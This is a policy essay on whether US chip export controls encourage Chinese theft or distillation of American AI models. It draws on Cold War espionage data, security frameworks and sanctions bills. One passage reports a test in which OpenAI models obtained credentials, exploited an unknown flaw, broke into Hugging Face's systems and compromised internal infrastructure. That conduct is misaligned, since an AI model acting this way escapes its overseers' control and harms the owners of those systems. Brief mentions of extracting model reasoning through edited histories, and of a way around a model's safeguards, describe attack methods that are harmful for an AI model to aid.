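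Elon Musk has said that xAI also distilled OpenAI's models, and xAI is not short of chips. Developers therefore distil for reasons other than scarcity, as we would expect if good models are simply worth copying. Nobody has published figures on how much xAI distilled, so its case cannot show whether scarcity makes distillation more common.

Researchers could test Xu's theory. He thinks a shortage of data is easier to fix than a shortage of chips, because companies can enter the data business cheaply once there is demand. If he is right, the independents should distil less as Chinese data vendors improve, even if chips remain scarce. If chip scarcity is the main cause of distillation, better vendors should have little effect on it.

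### Crime and espionage in the chip industry

The controls have certainly led to some illegal behaviour. The House committee writes that Chinese firms "turn to evasion, deception, and unauthorized access" where US law actually limits what they can get. Its best examples concern hardware. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, got TSMC to make the silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips by presenting the order as one for its own products. The timing of chip smuggling also fits the theory, since according to Gregory Allen it became large-scale only after October 2023.

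These cases show that companies will break rules to get restricted goods, but not that they will steal models because chips are scarce. Smuggling may even make model theft less likely, because a developer that can buy smuggled chips or rent chips abroad has less need of a stolen model. The committee also uses "steal" in what it calls a broader strategic sense, which includes conduct that existing law does not clearly cover, so it counts more thefts than a court would.

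A closer parallel comes from espionage against Taiwan's chip industry. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips*, which the American security company published in July 2025, describes three groups of hackers that it believes work for the Chinese state. Between March and June 2025 they sent deceptive emails to people in and around the industry:

- One group posed as job applicants to reach companies that design, make and supply chips.
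- Another approached analysts at large investment firms who specialise in Taiwanese semiconductors.
- A third tried to collect passwords at a Taiwanese chip company.

Proofpoint had seen only occasional attacks of this kind before March 2025. It says the increase "likely reflects" China's aim to make its own chips and depend less on foreign supply, particularly because of American and Taiwanese export controls.

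The timing fits a link to export controls, since the United States had restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and set new rules for chip factories in January 2025. But Proofpoint inferred the motive from the hackers' choice of targets and has no evidence from inside the Chinese government. It notes that China had made semiconductors a priority in successive five-year plans, so the hackers may have been serving an existing policy that the controls strengthened.

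Proofpoint also sees only what reaches its own systems. Other researchers had already reported Chinese attacks on chip companies, and Proofpoint says that many established Chinese groups have moved from email to other methods, such as exploiting weaknesses in network equipment. Email attacks by new groups could therefore increase even if total espionage stayed the same.

If Proofpoint is right about the motive, its report supports a premise of the theft argument, that the Chinese state chooses its targets according to what Chinese industry lacks. This evidence applies only partly to model weights. A country that cannot buy chips has an obvious reason to steal the knowledge of how to make them, because it could end the shortage. Stolen weights would save a developer one training run but would not relieve its shortage of chips.

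### East Germany under the Cold War embargo

The best evidence on espionage under an embargo comes from East Germany, because its spies' records survive. From the late 1940s, Western countries restricted exports to communist states through a committee called CoCom, which gradually extended its controls from weapons to industrial technology with military uses. East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, recruited engineers and other employees in the West and kept a database of what they delivered.

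Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this database to measure how much the espionage helped. The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, with keywords describing each item's contents. They used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industries, then tested whether industries that received more information caught up faster with the productivity of their West German counterparts. Productivity here means the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

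In simplified form, they estimated:

change in productivity gap over three years = ρ × (items received in the previous three years ÷ output) + other factors

The gap is the difference between the natural logarithms of West and East German productivity. The other factors include patent applications, the initial gap, and lasting differences between industries and between years. The coefficient ρ is the change in the gap for each additional item of information per million euros of output, and its estimated value is −0.049. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros, therefore narrowed the gap by 1.4 × 0.049, or about 0.07, which is roughly 7 per cent in relative productivity.

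The Stasi might have spied most on industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would have exaggerated the estimated effect. Glitz and Meyersson checked this in two ways, first using only the variation in espionage that came from informants already in place in 1970, then only the variation caused by productive informants who stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger estimates. The espionage also had no similar effect on the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which received none of the information.

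The 2017 version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* estimates that East German productivity in 1989 would have been about 6 per cent lower relative to West Germany's without the espionage. The version published in the American Economic Review (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) puts the figure at 13.3 per cent. The estimate more than doubled between versions, so its size is much less certain than its direction.

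### Whether the embargo caused the espionage

Glitz and Meyersson write that East German industrial espionage was largely a response to the embargo, and that the country relied on espionage more as the embargo intensified. They take this from historians' work. Their own calculations measure what the espionage achieved and don't test East Germany's motives.

Their yearly figures allow a rough test. They write that Western controls accelerated after Ronald Reagan was elected US president, and he took office in January 1981.

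| Year | Items received |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 12,145 |
| 1975 | 8,270 |
| 1979 | 6,740 |
| 1981 | 8,501 |
| 1985 | 10,487 |
| 1988 | 15,658 |

The number of espionage items nearly halved between 1971 and 1979, while the embargo was in force. It then grew by about 12 per cent a year from 1979 to 1981 and by 9 per cent a year from 1981 to 1988. Espionage increased after the controls tightened, as the theory predicts, but the increase had begun earlier and did not speed up. This result depends on the date chosen for the tightening, and an important tightening around 1980 would fit the theory better. East Germany's leaders had also decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computing, which would have created demand for Western secrets even if the embargo had not changed.

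These figures have a great advantage over Anthropic's because the thief recorded them, so better Western detection could not have inflated them. However, they count deliveries rather than attempts, and a valuable blueprint counts the same as a useless report.

Glitz and Meyersson also tested whether espionage helped more in industries where East Germany had less access to imports. They divided industries into four groups by how far West Germany's imports, relative to output, exceeded East Germany's. If stolen information replaced imports, the effect should have been strongest where this gap was largest. The estimated effect was instead weakest in that group, at −0.023, compared with −0.060, −0.073 and −0.057 in the other three, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the groups differed.

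Glitz and Meyersson suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Information was more useful where imports were scarce, but it was also harder to use without foreign equipment. A developer that steals a model but lacks the chips to run it would face a similar problem. The test is weak because East German imports were small in every industry, so the differences between groups mostly reflect how much West Germany imported. It provides little evidence about particular embargoed goods, and none about whether the Stasi tried harder to get them.

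Comparing East and West Germany has a similar weakness, because they differed in technology as well as in sanctions. The Barcelona School of Economics summary *The benefits of industrial espionage* describes espionage as especially important for states that are under sanctions or behind in technology. East Germany was both, as China is in AI. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that West Germany, which was neither, did much industrial espionage, but it also had little to learn from East German factories. Being behind could explain most of the difference even without an embargo.

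The returns were also so high that East Germany would probably have spied in any case. Glitz and Meyersson put the benefit at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks in 1988. The Stasi's own, lower estimate was more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year by the end of the decade. The whole foreign intelligence service had an annual operating budget of about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks, according to its last head. Even if these figures are far off, the gain was many times the cost, and a somewhat stricter embargo could hardly have changed the decision to spy. It could have affected how many informants the Stasi recruited and what it asked them to steal.

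### How far the Cold War cases carry over to model weights

East Germany stole technology to order for companies that lacked it. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. By September 1988 at least two informants had delivered technology for it. The Stasi also set up an office inside the company. But the state owned Carl Zeiss Jena, whereas China's AI developers are mostly private companies. No similar request from one of them for American model weights has become public.

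Stolen technology was often hard to use. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that the Soviet Union repeatedly had trouble using what its spies brought home, and that many acquisitions ended in technical dead ends. Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage helped East German industries most where they were already close to the West German level. The effect was −0.388 in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap and −0.032 in the quarter with the largest, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

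Such difficulties should matter less for weights, because a thief can run a model without knowing how it was trained. They matter more for stolen training methods, which engineers have to adapt to their own data and chips. Chinese developers are only about half a year behind, so they could probably use stolen weights or methods better than most East German industries used Western blueprints. The Cold War record may therefore understate what China could gain.

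East Germany's need for equipment applies better to China's situation. OODA Loop cites the historian Kristie Macrakis, who says that East German espionage "hit a wall" in the late 1970s and 1980s because advanced memory chips required far more spying and far more embargoed goods. East Germany tried to get both. *Out of Sight* (2008), an article in *Contemporary European History*, describes a West German businessman who handed over 3,000 smuggled semiconductors and a computer monitor in March 1985. East Germany used information and smuggled goods together, so the embargo did not simply push it from buying equipment to stealing secrets. China's developers might likewise want both smuggled chips and stolen model weights.

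The Stasi, however, received more than 8,000 items in an average year, so the amount it collected could rise or fall as policy changed, but the theft of a leading model's weights might succeed once or not at all. A stronger motive to steal might therefore be visible only in more preparation, such as recruiting an employee or mapping a company's network, and the evidence of that would be in Chinese intelligence files.

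## Whether the theft argument counts against the controls

If the chip controls increase the incentive to steal American models, the United States could relax the controls, keep them and protect its models better, or tighten both the controls and the protection. The greater incentive alone does not favour any of these policies, because the choice also depends on how often thefts would succeed, how much the controls delay China and what it would cost to protect the models.

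Relaxing the controls makes sense only if the reduction in theft would outweigh the faster progress Chinese developers would make. It might not reduce theft much, because Beijing has held back many of the H200s that Washington allowed, and China would still want to know what closed American models can do. The theft argument would also count against keeping any valuable secret. For example, a company that keeps its model weights private gives others a reason to steal them. Publishing the weights would remove that reason, but it would also give them to everyone, including potential thieves.

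Keeping the controls and securing the models makes sense only if developers can keep out capable attackers at a tolerable cost. The case for tightening both also assumes that stricter chip rules would delay Chinese AI development more than the extra theft they encourage would speed it up.

People who stress the incentive to steal generally want to keep the controls or tighten them. Matheny, who said the controls increased the need to steal, asked the Senate for chip controls and cybersecurity requirements together. Anthropic wants to tighten both, and *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company cited distillation as a reason for stricter export controls. Hansen (2026) wants penalties for distillation so that American developers have more time to make their models safe, a position set out in a student journal article, *The Case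 for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. AI 2027 is a forecast and does not recommend a chip policy.

Critics who want to loosen the controls rely on arguments other than model theft. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists smuggling, uneven rules among allies, Chinese adaptation and the costs to American companies as weaknesses of the controls, but it does not mention a greater incentive to steal models. It concludes that the controls should aim to slow China rather than stop it.

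### An illustrative break-even calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose that the controls add six months to the American lead and that a successful theft would erase twelve. The controls then pay off as long as:

months added > rise in the probability of theft × months erased

The controls would do more harm than good only if they raised the chance of a successful theft by more than 6 / 12, or 50 percentage points. If the chance were 10 per cent without the controls, they would have to raise it above 60 per cent.

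The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. It measures the harm to American companies in months of lost progress, for example because lower chip sales leave less money for research.

| Case | Months added | Months lost through costs | Months a theft erases | Break-even rise in the probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 0 | 12 | 50 points |
| Leaky controls | 3 | 0 | 12 | 25 points |
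| Costly controls | 6 | 2 | 12 | 33 points |
| Leaky and costly controls | 3 | 2 | 12 | 8 points |
| Theft of a model that erases only six months | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100 points |

Leaky controls do worse because they add less delay, which would lower the break-even point. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule. But leaks also reduce the incentive to steal, so theft would rise less.

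The controls seem to cost Nvidia little at present, since licensed sales to China were a tiny part of its latest quarterly revenue, although it might sell far more there if both governments allowed it. A loss that small would be unlikely to slow American AI by two months. The quality of the controls still matters, because controls that achieve little and cost a lot could do more harm than good even if they encouraged only a little theft.

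The starting case also assumes that a theft costs the United States twelve months whether or not the controls exist. If the lead would be only six months without them, a theft could erase only six. A better formula for a theft that wipes out the whole lead is:

expected lead = probability of no theft × lead in months

Suppose the lead is six months without the controls and twelve with them. If the probability of theft is 20 per cent without the controls, the expected lead is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 months. The controls lengthen the expected lead only if they raise the probability of theft by less than 40 points, to below 60 per cent. If the probability was already 50 per cent, the rise must be less than 25 points. In general, under these assumptions, the controls lengthen the expected lead as long as they cut the chance that the weights stay safe by less than half.

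Nobody knows how much the controls raise the probability of theft, but a rise of 25 to 50 percentage points would be hard to reach. The rise cannot exceed the probability of a successful theft with the controls in place, so if a developer's security holds that probability to 20 per cent, the controls can add at most 20 points. The most capable intelligence services would probably attempt a theft even without the controls, so the controls are responsible for only part of the risk.

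Matheny worried most that someone would use an AI model to develop weapons, and months of lead are a poor measure of that danger. If a stolen model helped someone cause a pandemic, the harm would far outweigh the benefit of a year's lead, so a small rise in the probability of theft could matter more than the delay. However, a country with plenty of American chips could train a dangerous model of its own, so relaxing the controls would not necessarily reduce this risk.

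### Security as a complement to the controls

Security and chip controls each make the other more valuable. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a theft erases the whole lead, each month the controls add to the lead is worth half a month on average. If better security cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the same month is worth 0.8 months. The controls also increase the value of security, because cutting the chance of theft by 10 percentage points saves an average of 1.2 months of a twelve-month lead but only 0.6 months of a six-month lead.

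RAND's five security levels describe which attackers a developer could keep away from its weights:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of those states |

Each level includes the protections of the ones below it. RAND's recommendations include keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer employees access to the weights, and hiring outside experts to try to steal them. Defending against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

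Developers reveal little about their security, partly because the details would help attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It designed them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop a state determined to break in. Such protections rank no higher than the third level on RAND's scale.

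An accident in July 2026 raised doubts about OpenAI's security. During a test, several of its models obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to an OpenAI statement that Hansen links to, the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) blame people rather than the models, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards and had not isolated the test properly. The incident did not involve stolen weights, but protecting weights also depends on stopping data from leaving a network, and OpenAI had failed to contain models it was watching.

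Outside assessments are no more reassuring, but neither Gladstone AI's warning about Chinese access nor the AI 2027 scenario is an audit of a real laboratory. The evidence therefore does not support a precise estimate of the probability that a theft would succeed.

Stricter security also slows research if it makes the weights harder for researchers to use. Suppose it cuts a twelve-month lead to ten, and that theft would erase the lead entirely. With a 30 per cent chance of theft, the original lead is worth 8.4 months on average. The shorter lead is worth more only if the new measures bring the chance of theft below 16 per cent.

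Distillation needs different defences because the distiller never accesses the weights. The newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a feature that Anthropic introduced to stop users from extracting the model's reasoning by editing a conversation's history. According to IAPS, a single network of resold accounts held 20,000 of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026, and such a network can move to another developer's service when one company blocks it. IAPS therefore wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set minimum defences for the whole industry.

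Sokhansanj recommends clearer antitrust guidance so that rival developers can safely share information about suspicious accounts. He also recommends that the government study how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities before it imposes stronger restrictions. His caution seems reasonable for new property rights, which would be hard to reverse and could hurt legitimate open models. Blocking fraudulent accounts has few of these drawbacks, and safeguards against distillation have reportedly already slowed Z.AI.

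### Controls on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled both chips and model weights, and BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) presented the two controls as a single package. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the weight control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts even GPT-5 below that threshold.

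BIS exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. It reasoned that an adversary who could download a better model would have no incentive to obtain a closed one. The earlier calculation of the gain from theft gave the same result.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule would have banned exports of the controlled weights to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or its closest partners could have stored them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

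If the US had controlled only chips, a Chinese company could have trained a model on American chips in a third country and sent the finished weights home. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* therefore listed a warning sign for cloud companies that helped customers from restricted countries train a model above the limit. Faegre Drinker notes that BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, like the one for chips. Controls on weights would not have been enough by themselves, because a company with enough chips could train a similar model itself.

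A licence requirement does not prevent theft, because thieves do not apply for licences. The storage standards could have made theft harder by specifying how companies should protect the weights they kept abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes security requirements as one of three parts of the framework, alongside the controls on chips and on weights. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, some provisions would not have applied until January 2026.

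BIS never enforced the weight control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed it in the same November 2026 document that restricted offshore compute. The government tightened the chip controls, which may increase the incentive to steal weights, while repealing a rule that would have required better protection of weights abroad.

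### Whether withholding models also encourages theft

In June 2026 the government restricted access to particular models instead. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the order applied even to foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from its other users, so it withdrew the models worldwide until 1 July. American Action Forum attributes the order to the models' hacking abilities and a reported way around their safeguards.

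Withholding a model can encourage theft more directly than restricting chips does. The size of the effect depends on how much better the withheld model is than the best one still available.

The best closed models can be much better at hacking than open ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, then the most capable open model at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of attack on none of 41 software flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20. It completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

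The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer would gain from those models. It is a fair guide to what a thief would gain, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The test with 41 flaws is only one benchmark, however, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the resulting overall score for cyber ability is uncertain.

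The June order affected allied governments and companies much more than China, where Anthropic did not sell Claude, but the allies have alternatives to stealing models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guaranteed access, keep open models in reserve and pool computing power with their neighbours. They do not expect most countries to train leading models themselves, because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the necessary computing power. Losing access is therefore more likely to push allies towards open models, many of them Chinese, than towards espionage.

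Withholding a model also makes some kinds of copying harder, because it prevents distillation and lets a developer with few users keep the weights on fewer machines. So when a government withholds a model, the weights become more attractive to steal but may be easier to protect. Chip controls don't make models harder to copy in these ways, so they depend more on separate security measures.

### Penalties for distillation and theft

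Penalties can make theft less attractive even if the chip controls have raised its payoff. IAPS argues that Chinese developers kept distilling American models because they stood to lose very little compared with the value of the models' answers.

Two Republican members of the House introduced the main bill in Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April 2026. As introduced, the bill would have the State Department identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish a list of them. A government committee would then vote on whether to add new offenders to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their American assets.

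The bill as introduced mainly concerns distillation, despite its title. It defines an extraction attack by how someone queries a model, for example through false accounts or against the developer's terms. Breaking into a server and copying the weights does not obviously fit that definition, although the bill's opening statement mentions the unauthorised acquisition of weights. Officials could infer an attack from the number and timing of the queries, without proof of what happened to the answers. The definition covers companies from any foreign country but not American ones, so a British developer could face penalties for distilling an American model in breach of its terms, while an American developer such as xAI could not.

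FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorses the bill because it would close a loophole that lets China avoid the chip controls. The loophole is only partial, since distillers still need many chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million up to 2031. In mid-November, Hansen was still calling on Congress to pass it.

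An older law may fit weight theft better. IAPS says the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from serious theft of trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026. IAPS wants officials to consider applying it to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but concedes that treating distillation as trade secret theft would be a new interpretation of the law. Closed weights are a much clearer example of a trade secret, because developers don't share them outside the company.

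The administration has also threatened penalties under its existing powers. On 23 July 2026, the day after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation. On 17 November, the Commerce Department answered questions about distillation by pointing to Bessent's post and other earlier statements, according to The Straits Times. The position seems not to have changed by 3 December, when VOA named the new chip rule and the obstacles to distillation as the pressures on Zhipu (Z.AI) and Moonshot.

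It is uncertain how much an Entity List designation would deter Chinese developers. A listing would matter most to a company that still depends on American technology, such as Moonshot, which rents much of its compute abroad. IAPS adds that a listing would mark the company as a risky customer for cloud companies and suppliers. BIS put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, but Anthropic still accuses it of distilling Claude in 2026. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better to punish distillation than to stop it.

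BIS could also use offshore compute licences to deter distillation and model theft, by refusing them for data centres that serve developers caught doing either. This would work only if it approved some other licences, because the threat of refusal wouldn't deter a company that expected to be refused anyway.

Critics often object that sanctions could endanger US-China talks on AI safety. Paul Triolo told Reuters in July that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" the planned AI dialogue and a September meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to CTV News. Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models.

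The threat alone did not end the talks. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, officials from both countries discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents in September and planned further talks around the Shenzhen summit in November. The channel was not working by then. Washington also released its rule on offshore compute as Trump left for that summit, which suggests it did not expect a major new restriction to stop the dialogue. Sanctions on a leading Chinese developer might provoke a stronger reaction, because they would single out a company that Beijing sees as a national success.
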